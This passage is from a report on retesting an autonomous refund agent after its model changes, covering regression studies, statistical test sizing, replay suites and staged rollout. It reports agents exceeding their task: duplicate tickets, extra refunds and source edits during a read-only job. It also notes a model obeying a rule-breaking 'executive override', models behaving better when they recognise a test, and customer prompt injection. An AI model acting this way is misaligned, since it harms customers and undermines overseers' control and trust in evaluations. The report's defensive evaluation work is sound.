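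*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, whose model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be retired. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate of correct answers was an estimated 13 points higher on the company's own questions and 8 points higher on a public set. Its rate of "I don't know" answers fell from 11.7% to 4.3% on the company's questions, but rose from 5.5% to 8.0% on the public ones. A deployer who tested only on the public set would have expected the new model to be more cautious, but it was less cautious on the company's questions.

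The old prompt worked surprisingly well with most of the candidates, but Casey and colleagues rejected two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the required output format. They also rejected a small Amazon model that was about nine points less accurate than the old model on the company's questions. They chose models from Amazon and Alibaba over Claude 4.5 Haiku, partly because of price and regional availability. A deployer's best replacement may therefore come from a different model family, although most research on regressions compares models within the same family.

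### Conduct that matters for autonomy

An agent with permission to act alone must also stay within its task, and newer models are not always better at this. In about a third of Toloka's strong regressions, the GPT-5.6 models did more than the task required, for example by opening a duplicate case or making further changes after the correct one. In one airline task, GPT-5.6 made the requested contact update and then created an extra ticket that called for no action. A refund agent might similarly issue a second refund on the same order.

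An update can also make an agent follow the rules better. In another of Toloka's tasks, GPT-5.5 accepted an "executive override" that broke a rule about order status, while GPT-5.6 resisted it. A vendor cannot test every deployer's limits, so the retailer has to find out which of its own limits a new model will follow. For example, the retailer might allow its agent to refund an order but not to change the customer's address.

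The evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while Mistral's Pixtral models refused only slightly less often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. The studies tested different models on different material, so both findings may hold. A deployer who stays within a family can expect somewhat fewer unexpected changes in behaviour, but still has to check for them.

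An overall safety score may also hide a change in one kind of conduct. Kaplan deliberately trained two small open models on harmful medical advice, which made them more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests. A single score across all the test questions would not have shown this. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning off, they became steadily worse as that share rose. Ordinary updates may not have these effects, but a retailer that turns off reasoning to save money should not assume that the agent's earlier record still applies.

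### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A deployer can compare two versions only if it knows the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers repeatedly asked for a single token, a word or piece of a word, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the options. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers it makes changes regularly but would not discuss specific cases.

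This check costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them. It finds prompts for which even a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the output, then resends those prompts at intervals. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a statistical test to ordinary text collected at different times. These methods can show that something changed, but not whether refund decisions got worse, so the retailer should rerun its own cases after an alert.

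Sometimes the change is large. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Faults in a vendor's infrastructure can also alter behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service.

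Small organisations are especially likely to miss such changes. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes an agent that staff had built for a large aerospace company's legal department. When someone asked how they would know if it stopped working correctly, nobody could answer.

### How far an old record predicts a new model

For clear-cut decisions, such as whether an unused item came back within 30 days, the agent's old record is probably a good guide. Even on Xu and Wu's demanding tests, more than half the questions in every comparison showed practically no change, and routine refunds should be more stable. But the retailer cannot assume that the old success rate still holds. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, a 2% regression rate is enough to turn a pass into a fail, and none of these studies measures routine work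 that precisely.

The record is a weaker guide when the agent has to weigh several rules, for example to calculate a partial refund on a bundle with a non-refundable fee. A reasonable starting assumption is that an update within the same model family will make roughly 5% to 15% of the difficult cases reliably worse, and often improve at least as many. The retailer will not know beforehand which cases will change. Its list of the old model's weak spots is still useful for choosing test cases, but it no longer shows which refunds are safe to leave unchecked.

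Work that changes records through several tools needs the most caution. The old model's track record shows that the task is feasible with this harness, but not that the new model will make each change once and then stop. The new model can also break exact output formats without warning, though a test of a few hundred cases should quickly expose a common formatting fault.

The old model's record is a poor guide to rare and serious misconduct by the new one, because it may not have revealed much even about the old model. If an agent oversteps its authority once in 2,000 cases on average, a record of 1,240 cases, like the one in IDC's invoice example, has a 54% chance of containing no such incident.

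## The case for rebuilding the record from scratch

The strictest response to a model update is a full reset, which gives the new model no credit for the old one's record. A deployer who expects most of the agent's decisions to stay the same can still favour a reset out of concern about the few that change, especially failures too rare for a short test to find.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose something close to this rule for certified agents. Their autonomy certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, and it applies only to a stated model, set of prompts and tools, and operating environment. The five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request, while an observer can only watch the agent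 or switch it off. The retailer's agent pays small refunds itself and asks about large ones, so it would probably need a certificate for the approver level.

To get a certificate, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The third party, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests and then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised version. A later change to the model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, because it may alter how the agent interacts with its user. With a new model, for example, the refund agent might stop asking about some large refunds, and nobody could tell this from its old certificate. When a certificate is invalidated, the developer must repeat the whole procedure.

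Feng and colleagues make an exception for minor updates, which could go through a faster procedure if approval of the earlier version makes the new case easy to review. They do not define "minor", and version numbers are a poor guide. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 sounds small, but it caused regressions in Xu and Wu's tests. The exception also weakens the case for a full reset, because the old version's approval then counts as evidence about the new one.

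An autonomy certificate covers how much an agent involves people, not how often it makes mistakes. An agent could ask a person about every large refund, as certified, and still get one small refund in twenty wrong, so the retailer would also need a track record.

### Whether the Agentic Trust Framework requires a reset

RuleMesh claims in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* that the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF) already contains a reset rule for model changes, but this cannot be confirmed. The Cloud Security Alliance's own presentation of the framework describes promotion gates and demotion after incidents, but gives no rule for a change of model. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's software with all 25 requirements in version 0.9.0 of the framework, and none of them concerns replacing the model.

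The rule could still exist, because those 25 requirements omit the rules for promotion and demotion. The full specification is on GitHub, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). RuleMesh is not affiliated with the Alliance, but it gives details missing from the Alliance's presentation, such as a one-level demotion after three minor incidents. It may have taken both rules from the specification.

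Even if the rule exists, no outside body checks whether deployers follow it. Carrington reports in *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework* that the framework has no working certification programme, only waiting lists for an assessment and a third-party audit. A retailer that wants a reset should therefore write one into its own policy.

### The argument in steps

The case for a full reset does not depend on any one framework. It has four steps:

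1. A track record is a sample of one system's behaviour.
2. An agent with a new model is a different system.
3. Nobody can list what differs between the two models, so nobody can say which parts of the old sample still apply.
4. The record was meant to show that serious failures are rare, and a short test of the new model cannot show that.

The deployer therefore has to collect a new record, and the new one has to be about as long as the old one.

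The first step is hard to dispute. RuleMesh illustrates the second. It asked three coding agents, each running a different vendor's model, to check an application against the same 118 data-protection requirements. All three found the same critical gaps, but two of them also edited the application's source files, although the task was meant to be read-only. The agents had different harnesses too, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, a deployer who compared only the findings would have missed the edits and judged the three agents equivalent.

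AI models differ most from ordinary software at the third step. When a programmer changes a refund calculator, a colleague can compare the two versions line by line and test the parts that changed. A new model may differ from the old one in billions of numbers, and a colleague can't tell by comparing them which refunds it will decide differently. Vendors' release notes describe general improvements. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would identify the affected cases and found none that worked everywhere.

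The fourth step is that a short test cannot replace the old record's evidence about rare failures. A few hundred test cases would quickly reveal a model that gets one refund in ten wrong, but the retailer needed months of supervised work to rule out failures that happen once in a thousand refunds.

Keeping the old record can also hide a new model's errors. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 decisions, all correct, when its model changes, and the new model then gets 10 of its first 100 wrong. The agent's combined accuracy is 99.1%, still above the framework's threshold for a Principal, although the new model's accuracy is only 90%.

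In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter, a game developer who built a group of agents to help run game projects, describes a similar case. After a vendor updated its model, one agent's emails to publishers became noticeably worse. His scoring system gradually discounts old results, so within two weeks it had moved the agent from sending emails by itself to drafting them for review. He believes that without the discount, the old record would have hidden the decline for months. This is one developer's account, and he gives no error rates.

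When an agent's underlying model changes, Schachter's system raises the uncertainty of the agent's performance estimate without a full reset. The system records this uncertainty separately from the estimate itself. For n results, the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), or 0.20 after eight results and 0.02 after 98. An agent can act immediately only if its uncertainty is 0.15 or less, so after a model change more of its work may go back to a person, even though no failures are added to its record. A full reset would raise the uncertainty to 1, the value for an agent with no results.

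The four steps do not justify discarding the old record entirely. Successive models usually have a lot in common, so the old record is some evidence about the new model. A defender of the reset can reply that studies have shown this similarity only for fairly common outcomes. Two models could agree on nearly every ordinary refund and still differ tenfold in how often they pay the wrong person.

### How many clean runs a new record needs

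Suppose the retailer defines a serious failure in advance, such as paying a refund to the wrong person. If the new model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. For the AWS window of fifty actions, it is 5.8%. At 200 refunds a day, a failure rate that high would mean nearly twelve serious failures daily. The table shows how many clean runs the retailer would need for stronger claims, and how long they would take.

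| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs needed | At 200 tasks a day | At 20 a day | At 2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | under a day | 3 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days | 15 days | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days | 150 days | 4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days | 4 years | 41 years |

The framework's four weeks at Junior level would be long enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 200 tasks a day, but far too short at 20. At 20 tasks a day, the retailer would need over four years to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and the vendor would probably retire the model before then.

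A clean trial is also weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. After n tasks without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is consistent with up to three serious failures, on average, in the next n tasks. If the volume of work is steady, whether high or low, those tasks take as long as the trial did. Six clean weeks are therefore consistent with an average of up to 23 serious failures over the remaining 46 weeks of the year.

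Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs is twice as good as a target of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. The retailer can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the trial would then need about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

### Why the runs are rarely independent

These figures are the best case, because the formula treats every refund as a fresh test. Many refunds are nearly identical. If an agent can handle one unworn shirt returned within 30 days, it can probably handle the next hundred, so those hundred add little evidence. Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for samples that contain groups of similar cases:

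effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose 3,000 refunds cover 100 kinds of complaint, with 30 examples of each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of runs is then about 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. Running the same case repeatedly has the same limitation, because it shows how consistent the agent is on that case but not how it would handle a different one.

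Failures can also share a cause. If the retailer changes its returns policy and the agent misreads the new wording, every affected refund may be wrong that day. An agent with memory can store a mistaken note about a customer and act on it for weeks. If a customer finds a message that tricks the agent into paying, they will probably use it again or tell others. The failure rate might then jump overnight after months of good work, because the earlier customers weren't trying to cheat.

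The reviewers also matter, because a run counts as clean whenever nobody notices a failure. If staff catch only half of the serious failures, 2,995 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. Staff who have approved hundreds of good drafts in a row may well catch fewer than half.

The old record has the same weaknesses, so they are not a reason to keep it. But because of them, a reset should specify which kinds of cases the new record must contain. If the agent spends six weeks on easy refunds, the retailer will have followed the rule but learned little about how the agent handles difficult ones.

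### What a reset discards and encourages

A model update leaves the harness unchanged, and some of the old evidence concerns only the harness. In Microsoft's implementation, nearly all of the framework's 25 requirements depend on parts outside the model, such as permissions, spending limits, logs and an emergency stop. A payment gateway that blocks any refund above $500 will still block it when the request comes from a new model. Auditing the gateway again would cost money and add very little information.

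Some apparent evidence about the harness depends on the old model, though. Suppose the refund tool has no protection against duplicate payments. If the old model never sent the same refund twice, its record would not show the fault. The GPT-5.6 models repeated calls more often in Toloka's tests, which suggests that an update could easily expose such a gap. A sensible rule would keep the evidence about controls that staff can test without the model, such as the $500 limit, and discard the assumption that the tools are safe because nothing has gone wrong.

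A full reset also makes every update expensive, which gives the retailer a reason to stay on an outdated model. Running both versions during the trial can prevent a lapse in autonomy, but it delays security fixes. If the new model resists prompt injection better, waiting months to finish its trial leaves customers' money exposed to a known weakness. The retailer would do better to switch at once and accept more human review until the new record is complete. The strict rule allows this, but a manager who will be blamed for the extra staff costs may not choose it.

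Managers may also be tempted to describe a large change as a minor one, which is a good argument for a rule with no exceptions. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, is more flexible. Organisations must document, test and approve every model upgrade or replacement before deployment, and review the vendor's release notes when they upgrade an external model. The draft does not specify how many test cases to run, so the people who want the new model in service could decide that fifty are enough. A full reset gives them less discretion, but it also forces them to treat a small revision like a change of vendor.

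Good public test scores would not replace the retailer's new record either. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that current agent benchmarks are not designed to guide real deployment decisions, especially in safety-critical areas. A high score may help the retailer choose which model to try, but it is weak evidence of how often that model will break the retailer's own rules.

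How long a reset takes depends mostly on how often the agent does the work. At 200 refunds a day, staff could check 2,995 decisions in 15 days. If each check took a minute, they would spend about 50 hours in total. That is a modest amount of work for a model that may last a year, so the retailer would have little reason to argue about how much of the old record still applies.

For rare, high-stakes work the reset is nearly pointless. Suppose the retailer receives two refund requests a month for more than $5,000. Even a year without errors on the old model would give only 24 cases and an upper bound of 11.7% on the error rate, and showing a rate below 1 in 100 would take more than twelve years. A defender of the strict rule can rightly reply that an agent should not have autonomy if nobody can collect enough evidence for it. But by that standard the old model should not have had permission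 to pay those refunds either, so the update removes no earned autonomy.

The hardest cases are retailers with moderate refund volumes. At 20 refunds a day, the old model could have earned a meaningful record over a year or more, but rebuilding that record with a new model would take 150 days even if nothing went wrong. A retailer in this position would gain most from showing that some of the old evidence still applies.

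## Retesting only what changed by replaying past work

A retailer that handles 20 refunds a day needs 50 days to collect 1,000 new cases, but after a year it has about 7,000 old ones. Although the old model made the decisions in those cases, the retailer can use the complaints, order records and correct outcomes to test any model. A set of such cases is called a replay suite, and a new version can work through 1,000 of them in a few hours. Delta requalification uses replay to retest whatever depends on the model and keeps the earlier evidence for everything else.

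### The argument against both extremes

*Earned, Not Configured* proposes that a model swap should suspend the evidence behind an agent's autonomy until the deployer has rerun the most important past cases and compared the results. The essay argues that trust belongs to the combination of task, harness and evidence. shyanming calls both a full reset and full carry-over lazy, because a reset throws away months of evidence and makes upgrades unworkable for the organisation, while carry-over treats the record as if the harness alone had produced it. shyanming credits this approach to retesting to a developer of database software, whose platform ties each certificate to one written procedure and one model. The essay gives no figures on how often such reruns catch a bad model.

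*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, bases the amount of retesting on the size of the change. Every safety-relevant change gets an impact analysis. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to core behaviour or physical authority may require a new evaluation of the whole system. The survey lists model replacement among the changes to analyse but does not assign it to either group. A new model could affect every kind of decision a refund agent makes, so the retailer should assume it does until tests show otherwise.

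This partly answers the strongest argument for a full reset, which is that nobody can list the differences between two models. The retailer doesn't need that list if it tests the agent across its whole job. It can keep its old cases, their correct outcomes, its list of known weak spots and its tests of controls such as the $500 payment limit. It can also start the new record with the old results at a reduced weight, so that, for example, 1,000 old decisions count for no more than 20 new ones.

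### Recording the change and choosing the cases

The retailer first writes down what is changing. IntuitionLabs recommends recording what triggered the change, the risk assessment, the pass criteria, the result for each case, who approved the switch and when it took effect. The record should also cover prompts, tools, memory and settings. If the prompt and the model change together, the retailer can still tell from a replay whether the new agent is good enough, but not which change caused a regression.

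Most of the suite should be a random sample of recent refunds, so that common complaints appear as often as they do in live work and the average score estimates live performance. Rare, harmful cases need a separate sample, because 1,000 random refunds might include only two above $5,000. One way to rank harm is by how hard an action is to undo. shyanming's scale does this, running from reading a record to actions that nobody can reverse, and it counts an action as irreversible if the only remedy is an apology. By that standard, a refund paid to a stranger's account needs far more test cases than a badly worded draft.

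Known failures and near misses also belong in the replay set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed suite that combines core workflows with previously observed failures and runs automatically whenever the model version changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logging near misses and "unsafe successes", where the system completes the task but takes a dangerous step along the way. For a refund agent, a near miss could be a payment to the wrong account that a reviewer stops, and an unsafe success could be paying the right customer without checking who they are.

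The retailer should score these cases separately from the random sample. It picked them because the old version got them wrong, and some of those errors happened by chance, so even an unchanged model would probably do better on them the second time.

Each documented change should also have at least one test case of its own. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested code that AI models had repaired after a change to a programming interface. A release check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. When one input exercised the documented change, that share fell to 6.5%. A model's release notes are usually vaguer than a programming interface's, but some changes are specific enough to test, such as a new limit on output length or a setting that no longer works.

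If runs are expensive, the retailer can focus them on the kinds of cases where the new version looks most likely to do worse. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) sort similar past cases into groups that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. They run a few cases from each group on the new version, look for changes in how the agent works, and rank the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. This found the affected groups sooner than a random order did, but it was tested only on software repair. Sheng and Lu found that no single warning sign worked on every task and that combining signs rarely beat the best one, so a ranking like this should supplement the random sample, not replace it.

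Every case also needs a correct outcome that is set independently of the old version's decision. If the retailer treats the old version's decisions as correct, every disagreement counts against the new version, even when the new version is right. Refunds that staff corrected or customers appealed already have a better answer on file. For the others, someone has to check the decision against the policy, ideally without knowing which version made it.

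### Running the old version against itself

Some of the differences between the versions will be random variation, which the retailer can measure by running the old version on the suite twice and counting the cases where the result changes.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a small open model on about 25,000 test questions. Simply repeating the run changed whether the answer was right in 1.3% of cases. Using different hardware or serving software, which in theory should change nothing, raised this to 2.4% to 2.8%. The model answered single questions with its randomness set to zero, so the rates for agents are probably higher.

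Agents vary more because a small difference early on can change the rest of the work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% five times in a row. A retailer that compared one run of each version could easily mistake such variation for an improvement.

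The retailer needs to make these baseline runs while the vendor still serves the old model. Live logs are a cheaper baseline, but they contain only one attempt per case, made with real customers and the tools in use at the time. Comparing those logs with a new version's simulated runs would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the simulation. Running the old version several times in the same simulation avoids this problem, and the retailer can reuse the saved runs for every later candidate as long as the simulation stays the same.

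### Setting the limits in advance

Before the new version runs, the retailer decides how much worse it may be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It uses 2 percentage points, but advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a review. At 200 refunds a day, a 1-point drop means two more wrong refunds a day. The retailer can work out whether the savings from less review justify that.

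The order matters because people who have already seen the results can choose a margin that lets their preferred model pass. IntuitionLabs makes the same point about pass criteria in general.

A test with an acceptable-loss margin is called a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that it starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, which the data must rule out. An ordinary test assumes that the versions are equal and checks for evidence of a decline, which makes it far too lenient when there is little data. If a suite of 100 cases shows three regressions and three repairs, an ordinary test finds no decline, but the new version could still be almost 5 points worse. The new version would fail a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin until the retailer had run more cases.

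A margin also needs a fixed reference point. If five updates each lose half a percentage point, accuracy falls from 96% to 93.5%, even if each update passed when compared with the one before it. The retailer can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with the accuracy at which the agent first earned its autonomy.

Some acts should fail a new version however high its average score. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a release that is five points more accurate overall but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as a ban on leaking personal data. Under Song's method, an agent must obey every prohibition in all the replay trials, while ordinary quality rules need a 95% pass rate. The agent also fails if the scorer cannot tell whether it broke a prohibition. Treating prohibitions separately is sound because paying a refund to a thief is a serious error even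 if the agent handles a hundred other refunds correctly. The specific thresholds, however, come from a proposed method with a constructed example, not from an experiment.

For the refund agent, the list of forbidden acts might include paying without authorisation, sending money to an account not linked to the order, and obeying instructions hidden in a customer's message. The list should be short, because no model will pass if it includes every minor breach of policy.

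### A worked refund example

Suppose the retailer replays a random sample of 1,000 refund cases. It allows a loss of 1 percentage point and no unauthorised refunds. The old version gets 960 cases right and the new one 965:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 10 |

The 25 cases are regressions and the 30 are repairs. *AgentDevel* (2026), a release procedure for agents, builds its decision on these two groups. The other 945 cases cancel out. With n as the number of cases:

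gain = (repairs − regressions) / n = (30 − 25) / 1,000 = 0.5 points

standard error = √(repairs + regressions − (repairs − regressions)² / n) / n = 0.74 points

95% interval = gain ± 1.96 × standard error = −0.95 to +1.95 points

The worst plausible loss is 0.95 points, so the new version just passes. If it had broken three more cases and repaired three more, its score would still have been 965, but the worst plausible loss would have been 1.03 points and it would have failed.

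It also passes only because the comparison is paired: both versions handled the same cases. If the retailer had tested them on two separate samples of 1,000 and got the same scores, the interval would have run from −1.17 to +2.17. Pairing removes the chance that one version gets harder complaints than the other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as an unpaired one. The reduction is smaller here because the two versions mostly make different mistakes.

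Suppose that three of the 25 regressions are unauthorised refunds. The new version fails, although the average has not changed. Those three cases lower the score by only 0.3 points, well within the margin, but at 200 refunds a day the same rate would produce about four unauthorised payments a week. The retailer could add a check outside the model to block such payments, then rerun the suite. Staff would have to keep approving the refunds until then.

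### How the old version's own variation changes the reading

Comparing the old version with itself shows how many of the 55 changed cases the retailer can attribute to the update. Suppose two runs of the old version had differed on 40 of the 1,000 cases, with the second run better on about 20 and worse on about 20. Roughly 20 apparent regressions would then have appeared without any update, and staff who investigated all 25 would waste most of their time. They should first rerun those 25 cases several times on both versions and investigate only those where the new version is consistently worse. If the two runs had differed on only four cases, nearly all the 55 changes would be due to the update.

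The interval already allows for this variation, so the retailer should not widen it again. But the self-comparison does show whether more runs would help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from running the same question again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first. If the new version varies as much as the old one and the gain remains 0.5 points, running every case five times on each version would give these intervals:

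| Cases on which the old version disagrees with itself | One run per case | Five runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 1,000 | −0.95 to +1.95 | −0.44 to +1.44 |
| 4 of 1,000 | −0.95 to +1.95 | −0.91 to +1.91 |

The new version fails if it takes a forbidden action in any run, even if its behaviour varies between runs. Paying an unauthorised refund in one run out of five is a failure because each real customer gets only one run. If the self-comparison shows that the old version sometimes does the same, that version should not have had its autonomy either.

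### Scoring thousands of replays

Software can score most refund cases by checking the final records for the right amount, the right account and no extra changes. The quality of a written explanation is harder to check, so many teams use another AI model as a judge. Even an unchanged judge can be biased towards one version of the agent.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared AI judges' scores with test results for successive versions of coding agents. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's scores supported an upgrade that the tests could not establish. The judges also wrongly accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent, which would inflate a new model's scores. In a separate test on customer service, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored.

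In Li's coding tests, correcting the judge using its known mistakes on the old version raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends having people check current outputs from both versions instead. The judge did little to reduce that work, since adding its scores to 80 hand-checked tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### What these tests cost and what they can detect

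The number of cases needed depends mainly on the margin and on how often the two versions' results differ. The table shows how many cases are needed, with one run per case, for a new version exactly as accurate as the old one to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Acceptable loss | 2% of results change | 5.5% change, as in the example | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 390 | 1,080 | 1,960 |
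| 1 point | 1,570 | 4,320 | 7,850 |
| 0.5 points | 6,280 | 17,270 | 31,400 |

The retailer's suite of 1,000 cases was therefore rather small. With a 1-point margin, an equally good version would pass only about 27% of the time. A retailer with 7,000 past cases could use 4,320 of them. If its agent varies a lot from run to run, as in the first row of the previous table, the retailer could instead run about 1,800 cases five times each. That takes more computing but fewer cases with checked outcomes, which are usually scarcer.

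Measured results broadly match this arithmetic. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model with a paired test, but they needed about 20,000 questions and the result was only just significant. They also tried to shorten one test by dropping questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. This removed almost half of the 12,000 questions and kept 86% to 89% of those whose results changed in two compressed versions of the model. A retailer should be wary of copying this, because a new generation of model may fail on cases the old one always got right. Dropping harmful cases just because the old version always handled them properly would be especially unwise.

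Repeating one task many times measures only how well an agent does that task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting the effect of a model upgrade on a single coding task required about 21 runs of each version. The upgrade also helped one agent more than twice as much as the others, which is another reason to test a model inside the harness it will use. For the refund agent, dozens of repeats make sense for a few dangerous cases, but running many different cases gives a better estimate of average performance.

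*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. Checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for an expensive agent at $5 to $15 a run. Replaying 4,320 refund cases on both versions would cost about $1,300 at 15 cents a run, a figure Bhardwaj uses for a customer-support agent.

Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one experiment it stopped after about 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every time, so the experiment shows how quickly the test can clear a stable agent, not how well it catches a drop in accuracy. A second technique, which compares patterns such as response length and number of steps, detected changes in behaviour in 86% of trials. A retailer could use it to decide what to check, though a longer response is not necessarily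 a worse one. Another version of Bhardwaj's method needs no new runs because it analyses stored logs, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot test an agent version that has not yet run.

Tools for this kind of testing are more developed for code than for business decisions. *ReCatcher* (2025), for example, checks code-writing models for regressions after fine-tuning, merging or a new release. Code usually comes with tests that show whether it works, while a retailer has to determine the right answer to each complaint itself.

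### Where replay falls short

The agent must not pay out real money during a replay, so it needs simulated tools. The simplest option is to record what the real tools returned, but recordings work only if the new version requests the same information. If it looks up a customer's earlier claims and the old version never did, the recording contains no result for that lookup. A crude simulator might return an empty result, and the agent might conclude that the customer had made no earlier claims.

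Song treats mistaking missing evidence for a verified negative as a common and damaging failure in live agents, and a careless replay can cause the same mistake. A better simulator has a copy of the order database as it stood on the day of the complaint and returns a clear error when it lacks the requested data. It must also update that copy when the agent makes a change, or the replay will miss duplicate refunds. Replaying conversations also requires a simulated customer, because the new version may ask questions the real customer was never asked.

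Old cases also cover only situations that arose under the old version. A new model might offer store credit more often, so that customers start to argue about its value, or write such accommodating replies that people submit weaker claims. The old agent's logs don't contain those conversations, so some of these effects will appear only in a live trial. A model that recognises a replay as a test may also behave better in the replay than with customers.

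These gaps limit what the retailer can claim about rare failures. Three thousand clean replays match the number of runs in 150 days of live work at 20 refunds a day, but they are evidence of a low failure rate only for complaints like those in the suite. Most of the retailer's refunds are familiar ones, and for ordinary mistakes on those, replay can replace most of a full reset, though it is much weaker against new kinds of fraud.

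The harness can also put the new model at a disadvantage. Its prompts may contain warnings about mistakes that only the old model made, or examples that suit the old model's habits. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* calls it a fundamentally flawed assumption that a newer model can replace an older one without new prompts.

Automatic checks have the same problem. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added rules that block an agent's action if it appears to break policy. For a leading model, success on tasks where a rule intervened rose from 33% to 67%, but results got worse on three tasks. Rules tuned on one model may also block too much on another, according to the paper. One candidate rule on baggage allowances was wrong in 40 of the 42 cases where it blocked an action.

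If the new version fails with the old harness, the retailer may want to adjust the prompts and try again. It should use one set of cases for these adjustments and keep another hidden for the final test. *AgentDevel* accepts or rejects each new version on the same cases that developers use to improve it, which makes it easy to fix those complaints without making the agent better at handling new ones. The final test must use the exact harness that will go live, and if the prompt changes later, the retailer must rerun at least part of the suite.

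## Restoring autonomy in stages during live work

After a successful replay, the retailer knows how the new version handles old complaints, but that version has not yet dealt with a live customer. The retailer can now give it real work in stages, keeping the old version as a fallback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out a typical order for systems where mistakes are dangerous. Offline tests and simulations come first, followed by shadow running and then a limited release. The team moves to full deployment only after testing its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a similar recommendation for agents, with an independent review between the limited and the wider release.

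The version under trial must stay the same throughout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing it before the tests and treating any later change as a new candidate. If the retailer rewrites a prompt halfway through, it should restart the count of clean cases.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version processes the same live complaints as the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. The new version can look up orders, while the retailer's software blocks its payments and emails and records the actions the new version attempted.

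Shadow running adds today's complaints, products and working conditions to the evidence from replay. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that act in the physical world. Shadow running revealed an average of 17 departures from policy and 8 cases of unstable retries per repetition that isolated tests had missed. The unstable retries appeared only under live timing, so the isolated tests caught none of them. Shadow running could similarly expose a refund agent that keeps repeating its lookups when the order database is slow.

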